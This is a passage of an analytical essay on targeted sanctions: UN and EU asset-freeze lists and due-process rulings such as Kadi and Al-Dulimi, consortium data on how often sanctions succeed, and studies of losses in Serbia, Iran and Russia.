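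The purpose of sanctions had changed along with the targets. The Taliban could end its sanctions by surrendering Osama bin Laden, but a businessman accused of paying for bombings faced no such demand. The freeze was meant to constrain him, and it had no natural end because nobody could say when the danger would be over. The rules also made little allowance for his living costs until December 2002, when the Council let governments release money for basics such as food, rent, medicine and lawyers.

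The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373* (2001), adopted 17 days after the attacks, went much further. It ordered all states to freeze "without delay" the assets of anyone who commits, attempts or facilitates terrorist acts, and of companies they control and people acting for them. It gave governments 90 days to report what they had done. But it named nobody and did not define terrorism, so each government has to decide whose assets to freeze.

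Resolution 1373 lets a government act the same day, without first persuading the fourteen other members of the Security Council. But a second country may judge the evidence differently and leave the same person's accounts open, or a government may apply the word "terrorist" to its opponents. The resolution creates no list of its own, so it has no procedure for getting off one. Someone whose account is frozen under it has to rely on the courts and officials of the country that froze it.

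### The Iraq list

On 22 May 2003, six weeks after American troops took Baghdad, Resolution 1483 ended the civilian trade embargo on Iraq. It also required all states to freeze the foreign assets of the fallen government, Saddam Hussein and other senior officials, and their immediate families, and transfer them to a new Development Fund for Iraq. The occupying powers controlled the fund's spending.

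The United Nations' *Security Council Committee Issues Non-Paper on the Implementation of Paragraph 23* defined senior Iraqi officials broadly, including deputy ministers, members of parliament and senior officers of the military and security forces. The Council's committee on Iraq gave a one-line reason for each person it named. For example, the Macao Official Gazette's *List of Individuals* (2004), printed more than a year after American soldiers had killed Uday Hussein, describes him as Saddam's eldest son and the leader of a paramilitary organization. It describes Ali Hassan al-Majid as a presidential adviser and senior member of the Revolutionary Command Council.

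These entries give only a person's position, with no allegation of theft. The position of the president's son was hardly in dispute, but this approach is a problem for people further from the centre, who might want to contest their connection to the regime.

Most of the money that governments recovered early on belonged to the Iraqi state, whose deposits were easier to find than assets Saddam Hussein had hidden behind front companies. In March 2003 President George W. Bush had already confiscated about $1.7 billion of this state money, which American banks had held frozen since the invasion of Kuwait. Other countries sent the new fund several hundred million dollars in its first year.

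The Iraqi case provides no evidence on whether asset freezes coerce rulers, because the regime had fallen before the Security Council acted. The freeze was a way of recovering assets. It may also have kept some money from the insurgency that followed, but nobody knows how much of the hidden wealth would have gone to the insurgents.

### Kadi: a freeze without evidence

A government can embargo another state without first proving anything in court. But a freeze on a named person stops him from using his own property, and if he is on the al-Qaeda list, he is also labelled a supporter of terrorism to his bank, neighbours and employer. A criminal court could do that to him only after a charge, evidence and a chance to answer. Governments defended the lists by saying that a freeze is a temporary precaution, not a punishment, but that description becomes much less accurate when a freeze lasts for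 ten years.

The UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001 on suspicion of financing al-Qaeda through a charitable foundation. The European Union copied the list into its own law, which froze his assets in every member state. Nobody showed him the evidence. He sued in the EU courts, which eventually joined his case with that of Al Barakaat, a Swedish foundation tied to a Somali money-transfer network.

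The challenges failed at first. In September 2005, the Court of First Instance endorsed the EU's practice and limited itself to basic scrutiny (Eckes, 2008, *Judicial Review of European Anti-Terrorism Measures*). It reasoned that EU members must obey the Security Council, so a European court could set aside the Security Council's decisions only if they broke the few rules of international law that no state may break. It found that Kadi's complaint about secret evidence did not meet that test.

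The European Court of Justice's *Kadi* judgment of September 2008 reversed this. The court annulled the EU regulation that carried out the Security Council's decision, as far as it concerned Kadi and Al Barakaat, because the EU had violated their rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to respect for their property. It did not claim any power over the Council itself. Tridimas (2009), in *Terrorism and the ECJ*, summarizes the principle that Council resolutions bind states in international law but cannot override the EU's own standards of fundamental rights. The judgment also confirmed that the EU may sanction individuals as well as states.

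The court kept the freeze on Kadi's money in force for up to three months so that the EU could repair its procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, read his reply, and listed him again in November 2008. He sued again and won in 2010. The UN took him off its list in October 2012, after a review by its new Ombudsperson. In July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed the last appeals against the 2010 ruling.

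The 2013 judgment required more of governments than the first one had. Besides telling a listed person the reasons and letting him respond, the EU now had to show a court, if he denied them, that at least one sufficient reason was well founded. It had produced no evidence for any of the allegations against Kadi. Doing so was difficult because it had received the UN's summary but not the intelligence behind it. If nobody would share the evidence, EU law required European governments to release assets that the UN Charter required them to freeze.

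### Al-Dulimi: from freezing to confiscation

Khalaf al-Dulimi's case came from the Iraq list. The European Court of Human Rights' *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland [GC]* (2016) describes him as an Iraqi living in Jordan who managed a company registered in Panama. The UN committee listed him and the company in 2004, believing that he had run the finances of Saddam Hussein's secret services. By his account, Switzerland had frozen his assets in 1990. After Resolution 1483, Switzerland changed its rules to allow it to confiscate such assets and send them to Iraq, and in 2006 it ordered that his be confiscated.

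Al-Dulimi asked the Swiss Federal Court to review whether he belonged on the list. According to European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016), the court checked only that the names before it matched those on the list. He then took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a convention that covers most of Europe.

The case raised what De Koker (2016) calls a potential conflict of norms, since the Security Council had ordered the transfer and the convention guaranteed a fair hearing. The court avoided the conflict by presuming that the Council had not meant to stop national courts from checking a listing, because nothing in Resolution 1483 expressly forbade it. The judges found by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated the right to a hearing, as the Swiss government's *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi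 case* (2016) reports. Switzerland should have checked that the listing was not arbitrary before acting on it.

This test is weaker than the one in the second Kadi judgment, because a listing can rest on some evidence, and so not be arbitrary, and still be wrong. The court also dismissed al-Dulimi's claims for damages. Under its reasoning, the Council could still pass a resolution explicitly barring national courts from reviewing a listing, and judges would then have to choose between the two obligations.

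### The Ombudsperson

The Council created the office of Ombudsperson in December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment. The office is for people who want to be removed from the al-Qaeda list, which now also covers Islamic State. The timing suggests that the Council was responding to the threat from European courts, though governments had already been asking for reform.

A petitioner writes to the Ombudsperson, who asks governments for information, interviews the petitioner and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. According to a United Nations notice, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing the name, it comes off after a fixed period unless all fifteen committee members want to keep it or someone refers the matter to the Security Council, where a permanent member could use its veto. This reverses the old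 rule, under which one government could keep a name on the list by saying nothing. A permanent member can still keep a name on the list if it is willing to defend its position in the full Council.

By 28 March 2025 the committee had decided 105 cases through the full procedure, according to the Ombudsperson's half-yearly report, *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* (Malanjum, 2025). It granted 72 requests and refused 33, removing 67 people and 28 entities from the list. This high success rate doesn't mean that two-thirds of the list was wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to apply and the Ombudsperson considers whether there are grounds to keep someone on the list today. A man who financed al-Qaeda in 2001 but has since broken with it can therefore succeed.

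The office is fragile. Richard Malanjum, the Ombudsperson, had been pressing the committee for more independence when he submitted his resignation in March 2025, effective that October. In one case he could not interview the petitioner on time because the UN had no money for the trip. In one of the three cases that closed in the same six months, a government never answered his request for information. His case reports stay strictly confidential even after a name is removed from the sanctions list, so a later petitioner's lawyer can't learn from them what persuaded the committee. The office's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

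The bigger gap is that the Ombudsperson doesn't cover every sanctions list. In June 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list, which the office does not cover. It also doesn't cover the Iraq list or the lists for countries such as North Korea and Libya. The officials and businessmen on those lists, for whom the reformers at Interlaken had designed the freeze, have only a "focal point" at the UN, which handles their petitions but can't issue a recommendation that takes effect by default. Having a friendly government helps, as figures from the United Nations (2024) show that committees removed at least four people at a member state's request while their own petitions were pending. Al-Dulimi could not have used the Ombudsperson either, which strengthened his case for a hearing in Switzerland.

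### Can a freeze be both sudden and fair?

Governments reply that proper procedure would undermine the freeze. A suspect who gets notice will move his money, and one who sees the evidence may work out who informed on him.

They are right about notice before the first freeze, as Haiti's officers had shown, and the courts have never disagreed. The European Court of Justice accepted in 2008 that a freeze depends on surprise and that the EU need not give reasons until it has locked the account. Similarly, national judges in fraud cases can freeze a defendant's assets without telling him and hear him soon afterwards. A hearing held after the freeze doesn't give the target a chance to move the money. The need for surprise was therefore no reason to refuse Kadi an explanation during the seven years before the first judgment. If al-Dulimi's assets had been frozen since 1990, it was also no reason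 to deny him a hearing by the time Switzerland decided to confiscate them.

The objection to disclosure is more serious, because an informant is in as much danger after the freeze as before it. The 2013 judgment therefore lets a government withhold evidence from the listed person for security reasons if it shows the evidence to the judges, who can then decide how much weight to give to something he was unable to answer. The Ombudsperson works in a similar way and has 22 standing agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified material. But most UN members have none, and a government that trusts neither a foreign court nor a UN official has to choose between protecting its source and defending the freeze. Some justified freezes will end because governments protect their sources. That seems acceptable when someone has been without his property for ten years, but much harder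 to accept in the first weeks of a freeze.

The problem is smaller for rulers. It is public knowledge who the president or defence minister is, and the office alone may justify listing him. The secret evidence concerns the relatives, business partners and front companies around him, which often hold the money.

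## How often UN targeted sanctions achieved their purpose

Freezes and travel bans usually don't change what their targets do, so governments may be less willing to put up with the lawsuits. The best evidence comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars and officials who studied the UN's targeted sanctions since 1991. By its later count, the sanctions coerced their targets about one time in ten, constrained them about one time in four, and sent an effective signal about as often as they constrained.

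Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert directed the consortium, and the Swiss, British and Canadian governments paid for the work. Its members included the main writers of the Interlaken, Bonn-Berlin and Stockholm manuals, so people who had helped to design targeted sanctions were also evaluating them. They had some reason to find success, which makes the low success rate they reported for coercion more believable but means their more favourable findings need closer scrutiny.

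### How the researchers scored sanctions

Sanctions on a country can change over the years. The UN's measures on Somalia began in January 1992, and twenty years later they had different targets and a different purpose. The consortium therefore divides each country's sanctions into episodes, periods in which the measures, targets and purpose stay the same. A new episode usually begins with a new Security Council resolution.

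For each episode, researchers decide whether the Council was trying to coerce, constrain or signal (it can be all three) and give two scores for each purpose. The first, from 1 to 5, rates the outcome. For coercion, 1 means the target ignored the Council, 3 means it made significant concessions, and 5 means it met all the main demands. The second, from 0 to 5, rates how much UN sanctions contributed to that outcome. A 0 means the sanctions made the target stronger, 2 means other measures seem to have mattered most, 3 means sanctions reinforced other measures, and 5 means sanctions were the most important factor. Sanctions count as effective for a purpose only if the outcome scores at least 4 and the contribution at least 3.

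The contribution of sanctions is much harder to score than the outcome, because other measures were in use alongside them in all 56 episodes that the consortium examined in its first report, *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012). Diplomats were negotiating in more than 90 percent of the episodes, peacekeepers were present in 59 percent, and military force was being used in 55 percent. To separate the effects, researchers looked at what else was happening and whether the target mentioned the sanctions. The consortium admits that its database contains thousands of "semi-subjective judgments".

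Libya is one of its few examples of successful coercion. The Council imposed sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of Pan Am flight 103. On 5 April 1999 Libya handed two suspects to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands, and it later paid compensation and renounced terrorism. The researchers scored this outcome 4 rather than 5 because the terms differed from those in the original resolutions.

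The episode that the consortium's database counts as a success begins on the day Libya handed over the suspects and the Council suspended the sanctions. The database therefore records the success under the 53 months when the sanctions were suspended, rather than the seven years when they were in force. This was the third Libyan episode, so if the first two count as failures, Libya contributes one success and two failures, even though the Council eventually got most of what it wanted. The success rate per episode can therefore be much lower than the share of sanctions programmes that eventually work.

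### UNITA and the contribution score

Under the consortium's rules, each of the Council's three steps against UNITA in Angola, in 1993, 1997 and 1998, would begin a new episode.

The Council wanted UNITA to stop fighting and keep to a peace settlement. UNITA signed one in 1994 but later went back to war. A researcher might give the early sanctions a 2 for coercion, the score for a target that only negotiates, or a 3, the score for significant concessions. Neither score is high enough for the sanctions to count as effective.

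The last episode is harder to score. In February 2002 government troops killed Jonas Savimbi, UNITA's leader, and the war ended within two months. The Council had got what it wanted, so the outcome could deserve a 4 or a 5. A researcher who believes the army won the war would give sanctions a 2 for their contribution, which would make the episode a failure. Another might think the bans on fuel, arms and uncertified diamonds had left UNITA too weak to resist the army, and would give sanctions a 3, enough for the episode to count as a success.

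Whether sanctions constrained UNITA is a better test than whether they coerced it, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk use the third Angolan episode as an example of sanctions better suited to constraint. Investigators can partly tell from diamond sales and fuel prices whether UNITA had to pay more for its war or fight it differently. But the government's army was also making the war more expensive for UNITA, which makes the effect of the sanctions hard to isolate. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium found that UN sanctions seem to work better when the UN takes a side, and it noted that the Angolan measures narrowed from UNITA to Savimbi himself. But when the UN sides with a government that is fighting the same rebels, it becomes even harder to separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the army.

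The same problem arises in Liberia, which the consortium uses as its example of effective constraint. In May 2003 the Council banned Liberian timber exports and added people to its travel ban list, and in August President Charles Taylor went into exile in Nigeria. By then rebels had come within ten kilometres of the capital, and a war crimes court had indicted him. Sanctions may well have left Taylor with less money for his soldiers, but he faced more urgent threats.

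### The rates, and why they fell

Some writers still quote the consortium's preliminary figures from 2012. Biersteker and van Bergeijk give the later success rates for each purpose, and Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues (2018) put the overall rate at 22 percent in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)*.

| Purpose | Effective, 2012 figures | Effective, later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
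| Constrain | 42% | 27% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |
| All purposes together | 31% | 22% |

The percentage in the bottom row is a share of possible successes, not of episodes. In 2012 the researchers counted 168 possible successes, one for each of three purposes in 56 episodes, and found 52 actual successes, or 31 percent. A single episode can supply up to three of them. Only six of the 52 were successes at coercion.

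The drop must have come at least partly from the researchers changing some of their scores or redrawing some of the episodes, as one would expect when they finish a draft. The later database used the same rule for what counts as effective, but it included more cases. The Graduate Institute's *Targeted Sanctions* describes 63 episodes from 23 sets of country sanctions, up from 56 episodes from 16 sets in 2012. In 2012 the researchers had found 22 successes at constraint and 24 at signalling, whereas the later rate of 27 percent for each amounts to only about 17 of the 63 episodes. Even if all seven added episodes had failed, at least five of the earlier successes at constraint and seven at signalling must have disappeared. The number of successes at coercion hardly changed, since 10 percent of 63 is still about six.

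The later rates are better because they come from the completed database and cover more countries. But the revision also shows that none of these rates is very precise, since the rate for constraint fell by 15 percentage points when largely the same researchers applied the same rules to mostly the same cases. The finding that coercion rarely works held up much better than the finding that constraint often does.

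The 2012 study left out Iraq, Lebanon, Rwanda, and Eritrea and Ethiopia, partly because some of these sanctions were limited in scope, fieldwork was difficult and money was short. The later database is supposed to include every targeted UN sanction since 1991, and its coding rules mention Iraq, so it apparently covers the measures that replaced the embargo in 2003. But it excludes all periods of comprehensive sanctions, so neither version includes the Iraq embargo. The consortium's rates therefore can't show whether targeted sanctions work better than the embargo did.

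The later rates also reflect the situation on 1 January 2014, so they exclude the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which might have counted as a successful use of coercion. The Graduate Institute's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* announces an update for 2025–26 through a research network based at Ghent University.

### Is coercion the wrong test?

Targeted sanctions are easy for governments to adopt because freezing a general's bank account costs the sanctioning country's exporters almost nothing, whereas an embargo can shut them out of a market. A sceptic could say that governments like targeted sanctions because they are cheap and look humane, and that a 10 percent success rate at coercion shows how little they achieve.

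The consortium replies that sanctions should not be judged only by whether they coerce. *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions* (Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert, 2016) disputes the common assumption that sanctions are meant to force a change of behaviour and that more economic pain brings more political gain. In 2012 the consortium advised policymakers to stop calling for "crippling" sanctions, because the phrase reflects the theory that Galtung had criticized 45 years earlier.

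The consortium has a point, but the rates for the three purposes are measured against different standards. Sanctions score a 4 for coercion only if the target meets most of the Council's demands, but they can score a 4 for constraint if the target's costs rise enough for it to make minor changes in strategy or say it may be in difficulty. A rebel group that has to buy its rifles from a more expensive smuggler might reach that level while fighting as hard as ever. Sanctions may be better at constraining than at coercing, and the reasoning behind the two purposes suggests they should be, but part of the gap between 27 and 10 percent comes from the easier standard.

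The signalling score has a similar weakness. Half of it measures how clearly the Council states a norm, which the Council can achieve by drafting its resolution well, whatever the target does. The other half measures how isolated the target becomes, which is a test of the sanctions themselves.

The consortium takes the purposes of sanctions from the text of the resolution and the design of the sanctions, not from what officials say later. This partly guards against governments that redefine their purpose after a failure. But it found that all 56 of the original episodes sent a signal about some norm, so every episode that failed to coerce could still count as a success at signaling. For a government that needs the target to stop doing something, the 10 percent figure is still the relevant one.

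### The one-in-three figure

Writers on sanctions often quote a higher success rate of about one in three, which comes from a database of almost 200 cases at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research institute. The two databases differ in almost every way that matters, so the 23-point gap between this rate and the 10 percent for targeted sanctions does not measure the effect of moving from embargoes to targeted sanctions.

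The Peterson database mixes targeted sanctions with comprehensive ones, so its success rate does not describe embargoes alone. It includes sanctions by single states, which can penalize a dependent trading partner over a modest dispute, while the Council acts only on threats to international peace. It measures success on its own scale, and its cases go back to the First World War, long before the UN used targeted sanctions. It also counts whole cases instead of episodes, so a long programme that fails in its first two phases and succeeds in its third can count as one success, with no failures recorded.

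A fair comparison of targeted and comprehensive sanctions would need similar disputes under each. The closest examples in the consortium's 2012 report are Yugoslavia and Haiti, where comprehensive sanctions followed targeted ones. The change made the sanctions more effective in Yugoslavia but less effective in Haiti, where the regime became much more repressive, presumably because it had little left to lose. Two cases with opposite results don't settle which kind of sanction works better, but Haiti suggests one advantage of starting with targeted sanctions, which is that a ruler who still has something to lose has a reason to negotiate.

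### Threats that work, and cases that were always hard

Both databases may also understate how well sanctions work, because they include only sanctions that were imposed. Threats of sanctions tend to work better than sanctions themselves, but if a ruler gives in to a threat, the sender has no need to impose sanctions and the success isn't recorded.

Suppose the Council threatens 100 rulers with sanctions and 40 give in. It then imposes sanctions on the other 60, and six of those give in later. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 10 percent, although the Council had changed the behaviour of 46 of the 100 rulers. The consortium records threats only where sanctions followed, so its data leave out threats that worked without them.

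Nobody knows how large this effect is. Biersteker and van Bergeijk mention two leaders for whom a threat was reportedly important. Ali Abdullah Saleh gave up the presidency of Yemen in 2012, and Salva Kiir, the president of South Sudan, made the smaller concession of signing a peace agreement in 2015. Both men also faced armed opponents at home, so a threat's contribution is as hard to measure as a sanction's.

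Threats can't entirely replace sanctions, because a sender that never acts on its threats soon loses credibility. A sanction that fails against one ruler may therefore still be worthwhile if it makes the next ruler take a threat seriously. This is a fair defence of some failed sanctions, but not of those that hardly hurt their target, because they make the next threat less credible.

The Council also tends to take on hard cases. The consortium points out that by the time the Council acts, people are often already being killed, diplomacy has fallen short and nobody wants to send an army. Slightly more than half of the 2012 sample concerned armed conflicts, 18 percent concerned terrorism, and only about 11 percent concerned nuclear programmes, all of them in Iran and North Korea. The consortium found rebels and terrorist groups harder to coerce than governments. The 10 percent rate is therefore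 a poor guide to how an ordinary government would respond to a limited demand. It may well be too low, although the UN has too few such cases to show by how much.

### What the successes had in common

The best-known condition for success is heavy trade between the sender and the target. In the Peterson data, sanctions succeeded almost half the time when that trade had been worth more than 10 percent of the target's GDP, compared with a third of the time overall, probably because the target had more to lose. But countries that trade heavily with each other also tend to be on better terms, and a friendly government may give way partly to stay friendly.

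The trade figure is also of limited use for judging asset freezes, because their effect depends on how much of the target's own wealth the sender can reach, which neither database measures.

Successful sanctions tend to work early. Biersteker and van Bergeijk cite research in which about 40 percent of successes came in the first year, while at least 60 percent of failures lasted more than three years. The 40 percent is a share of successes, not of all sanctions. If a third of sanctions succeed overall, then about 13 in a hundred succeed in the first year and about 20 succeed later.

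One reason is that economies adapt to sanctions, and once growth resumes, people conclude that the worst is over. But the pattern also arises partly because senders usually lift sanctions that have succeeded and keep those that haven't. A long-lasting sanction may have failed for a reason that was present from the start, such as an impossible demand. The figures are therefore stronger evidence for acting quickly than for giving up after a year.

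Narrow demands help too. Libya could hand over two named suspects and show that it had done so, while a government told to improve human rights in general can't be sure when it has done enough. When the demand is narrow, the sender can offer to lift the sanctions in return, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk credit the Libyan breakthrough partly to the promise of a suspension. But a sender can raise its success rate just by asking for less, so a high rate for narrow demands is no reason to drop a more important demand.

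Broad participation leaves a target fewer ways around the sanctions, and sanctions from an organization the target belongs to look more legitimate than those of a foreign rival. Libya understood this, and in the 1990s it got African and Arab governments to oppose enforcement of the UN's measures. The consortium found that coercion could succeed even if the Council vote was not unanimous or permanent members had reservations, but that it helped if regional organizations had already imposed their own sanctions. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, made a particular difference in its region. Its members controlled the borders that smugglers had to cross, which probably mattered more than how many Council members voted for the sanctions.

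Biersteker and van Bergeijk report that monarchies and regimes built around one man are more vulnerable to sanctions than military governments and one-party states, because they have tended to rely more on money from abroad. This gives some reason to think that freezing rulers' personal wealth can work. A ruling party can also replace a sanctioned official more easily than a royal family can replace its king.

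The consortium's list of what successful coercion had in common closely resembles the Stockholm report's advice. Sanctions worked better when the Council named its targets at once, included the regime's main supporters and did not delay the measures. Adding a ban on diamonds or another commodity helped, while an arms embargo on its own was among the weakest measures. Sanctions limited to one region of a country tended to fail because companies found it hard to keep their dealings with the rest of the country separate.

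Most of this is sensible, and delay had already proved harmful in Haiti. But the list is based on six successes, and the researchers recorded more than 280 variables for every episode, so some patterns will appear by chance. Coercion also succeeded more often where peacekeepers were present, but they may have been there because the parties had already agreed to stop fighting. The consortium itself says that these correlations do not prove cause.

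The consortium also found that successful coercion tended to come with harm to neighbouring countries, diversion of public money and more authoritarian rule. Failed attempts were less likely to cause such problems or to hurt civilians, and the consortium suggests this may be because they had less effect of any kind. It found humanitarian harm in 39 percent of all 56 episodes. Six successes are weak evidence, but they suggest that targeted sanctions strong enough to coerce a government are also the most likely to hurt people who are not on the list.

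## Who bore the losses: rulers, their firms or the public

Reformers promised that asset freezes would shift the losses from sanctions away from the public and onto its rulers. We can test this by looking at the ruling group's share of the total loss, the size of that group's loss, and whether the group changes its conduct. A freeze can put most of the loss on the ruling group even when that loss is small and the group's conduct stays the same.

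### Share, size and conduct

In an example with invented numbers, an embargo costs a country $10 billion a year, and the ruling group (the president, his ministers, their families and their business partners) bears 5 percent of that, or $500 million. A freeze aimed at the same group costs the country $200 million a year, but the group bears 80 percent of it, or $160 million. The freeze puts a far larger share of the loss on the rulers, yet the embargo costs them about three times as much. If the policy the sender objects to is worth $300 million a year to the group, only the embargo gives it a financial reason to stop.

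Now suppose the president uses treasury money to pay his friends $120 million in compensation. The group's loss from the freeze falls to $40 million, and the public's loss rises from $40 million to $160 million. The total is still $200 million, but the public now bears 80 percent of it.

*On Target?* (Draca, Garred and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model to make the case for targeting. The policy that the sanctions are meant to end is worth *b* to the rulers. They bear a share *β* of the sanctions' total cost and value a dollar of their own income *α* times as much as a dollar of anyone else's. The smallest total loss that makes them abandon the policy is *b* / (*αβ* + 1 − *β*). With invented values of $3 billion for *b* and 5 for *α*, an embargo that puts 5 percent of the loss on the rulers has to cost the country $2.5 billion, while sanctions that fall entirely on the rulers have to cost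 only $600 million.

In the model, rulers care somewhat about the public's losses, whether from altruism or because they need popular support. If they didn't care at all, the embargo would have to cost $12 billion before their 5 percent share reached $600 million. Targeting is therefore most valuable against the most selfish rulers. But the model sets no limit on the loss the sender can impose. If the rulers keep only $200 million within the sender's reach, even a freeze that hits only them can't cost them $600 million.

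Most of the evidence on these questions comes from companies, because companies publish accounts and rulers usually don't. But a company's loss can be very different from a ruler's. If a sanctioned steel company loses $100 million and a minister owns a fifth of it, the minister loses about $20 million. A president who owns none of it loses only what the company or the minister would otherwise have done for him.

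### Milošević and his circle

During the Kosovo conflict, the European Union tried to aim its sanctions at Yugoslavia's ruler rather than his people. In September 1998 it banned the Yugoslav airline JAT from its airports, according to Agence France Presse's *List of International Sanctions Against Serbia* (2000). On 10 May 1999, while NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, the EU banned visas for 300 people close to the regime, a figure given by Agence Europe (2000). The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 10 May 1999 implementing Common Position 1999/318/CFSP* (1999) lists Slobodan Milošević, his wife, his brother, his daughter and his daughter-in-law first.

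The financial measures were broader. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1294/1999* (Council of the European Union, 1999), adopted that June, banned investment in Yugoslavia as well as freezing funds. An investment ban also harms the workers a new factory would have hired. The Council of the European Union (2000) declared support for sanctions on the regime "without penalising the Serbian people", and in February 2000 it eased the air embargo.

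Milošević lost the presidential election of September 2000. On 9 October, EU ministers called for an end to all the sanctions imposed since 1998 except those on him and his associates. The Council of the European Union's regulation of that November recorded this call and confined the freeze to this group. Very few military officials were on the new list, according to Agence Europe's *Very few military officials are on the list of Yugoslavs* (2000). By February 2001 the visa ban covered 600 people, and the EU cut it to 13: Milošević, his family and people named by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The EU then reduced the freeze to the same list, according to a British minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard, 2001).

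The visa ban does well on the first test because it did almost no harm to ordinary Serbs. How much the rulers lost is unknown. RFE/RL's *EU Drops Sanctions On Milosevic, Family, Associates* reports that when the EU dropped the asset freeze, it was still unclear what assets, if any, the freeze had covered.

There is also no good evidence that the sanctions changed Milošević's conduct. He withdrew from Kosovo after eleven weeks of bombing, and voters removed him the next year. The freeze that covered only his circle came after he lost office, so it can't have helped remove him. It may have kept them from funding a comeback. EU sources told RFE/RL that the sanctions ended because the people on the list no longer posed a threat.

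### Iran: what share prices revealed

The data for Iran are better because part of its rulers' wealth was in companies listed on the Tehran Stock Exchange. Two organizations that Western governments linked to the nuclear programme held large stakes in these companies: the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with extensive business interests, and Setad, a conglomerate controlled by Ali Khamenei, who as Supreme Leader had the final say on nuclear policy.

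Draca and colleagues found 75 entities described in American, EU and UN sanctions documents as belonging to the Guards or Setad. Six were listed on the exchange, and the 75 held shares in another 44 listed firms. The researchers treated these 50 firms as the target group and compared them with 88 listed firms that had no known link to either organization.

They looked at how share prices moved when an end to the sanctions became more likely. The sanctions had arrived piecemeal and hit different targets, but a nuclear deal would lift them together. In November 2013 negotiators met in Geneva, starting a few hours after the Tehran exchange closed for its weekend. Encouraging reports came out during the two-day closure. The exchange reopened on Saturday, and the negotiators announced an interim deal early on Sunday, before trading began.

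Over those two days, shares in the unconnected firms rose about 1.3 percentage points more than usual, and shares in the target firms about 3.8 points more. These gains added about $465 million to the value of the Guards' and Setad's holdings. They are also evidence that sanctions had hurt the firms, since firms that sanctions had not hurt would have had little to gain from their removal.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the rulers' share. The Guards and Setad owned about 10 percent of the exchange by value. If the study's average gains apply to all listed firms according to their size, the whole exchange gained about $2.3 billion, and the two organizations received about a fifth of it. Sanctions therefore hit them about twice as hard as their holdings alone would suggest, but other shareholders bore most of the loss. The calculation leaves out workers and shoppers. Iran's wealthiest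 households did far better under sanctions than its poorest, according to Phenomenal World (2023), an online magazine.

The target firms' shares had lagged in the weeks before the Geneva deal, so their jump in price might have been a rebound. To check, the researchers compared the target firms with the others over all 388 two-day periods from April 2012 to July 2015, and found the largest gap at Geneva. They also measured prices on other days of heavy news about the talks. The two organizations' holdings gained a total of $1.2 to $1.3 billion over seven or eight days of clear progress. When Donald Trump, who opposed the deal, won the American election in 2016, the target firms fell by about 3 points and the others by 1.7.

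The researchers estimate that full relief was worth about $1.8 billion to the Guards and Setad, based on strong assumptions about how much Trump's victory raised the chance of renewed sanctions. The estimate covers only listed shares. Reuters had put Setad's property holdings at $52 billion in 2008, and nobody knows how much value those holdings lost.

The study measures an owner's loss. In Setad's case this is close to a ruler's loss, because the conglomerate's income let Khamenei operate without asking parliament for money. But the Guards' businesses grew partly out of services for soldiers and veterans, so those businesses could have lost value without making any commander poorer.

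It is also unclear how much of the effect came from asset freezes, because by 2012 Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil and SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, had cut off a number of Iranian banks. Setad's firms became more sensitive to sanctions news than the unconnected firms only after the US Treasury listed Setad's network in June 2013, which suggests that listing mattered. But their shares did not fall significantly on the day of the listing, and firms on the sanctions lists generally gained about as much from good news as unlisted firms in which they held shares. Draca and colleagues call the evidence on this point "not conclusive".

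### Russia: two studies that disagree

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU sanctioned Russian officials, businessmen and companies but did not embargo the whole country, so Russia is a better test of targeted sanctions than Iran. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) identified 584 sanctioned companies, including firms linked to listed businessmen, and found financial accounts for 545 of them. They compared these firms and their subsidiaries with about 78,000 others in the same countries and industries from 2012 to 2016. Comparing firms within an industry matters because the oil price collapsed in the same year the sanctions began.

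On average, a sanctioned company lost about a quarter of its revenue, more than half the value of its assets and a third of its staff, relative to its unsanctioned peers. The researchers warn that such comparisons understate the harm if foreign banks avoid every Russian arms maker, because unsanctioned firms then suffer too, and overstate it if customers move from a sanctioned firm to its rival. The sanctioned firms were also far larger, with average revenue of about $700 million compared with $11 million for the rest, so the two groups may have coped differently with the crisis for reasons other than the sanctions.

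Ahn and Ludema looked at 374 firms that the Russian government had classed as important to security, the economy or the financial system. The 40 under sanctions lost no revenue on average compared with their peers, and the damage to their assets and staff was about half that suffered by other sanctioned firms. The researchers infer that the state shielded them.

*The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn 2022), a presentation of the same research, estimates that the targets together lost roughly $95 billion, or 4.2 percent of Russia's 2013 GDP, and that the strategic firms would have lost another $77 billion without protection. Ahn treats the $77 billion as a cost that moved to the Russian government, which brings the total to 7.5 percent of GDP. Both sums are much less certain than the losses per firm. Ahn describes the $95 billion as a naive extrapolation, and the $77 billion assumes that every dollar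 a firm was spared cost the state a dollar. Ahn also worked for the US State Department, which helped choose the targets.

Nigmatulina (2022), in *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost*, reached nearly the opposite result. Using data on over 600,000 Russian firms and sanctions from 2014 to 2020, she found that sanctioned firms ended up with 35 percent more capital and 21 percent more revenue than unsanctioned firms. Nigmatulina (2023), a draft of the same paper, puts the gain in capital at 38 percent, and in another version she finds that sanctioned state-owned firms got 60 percent more. She attributes the gains to subsidies, state contracts and loans that more than offset the sanctions.

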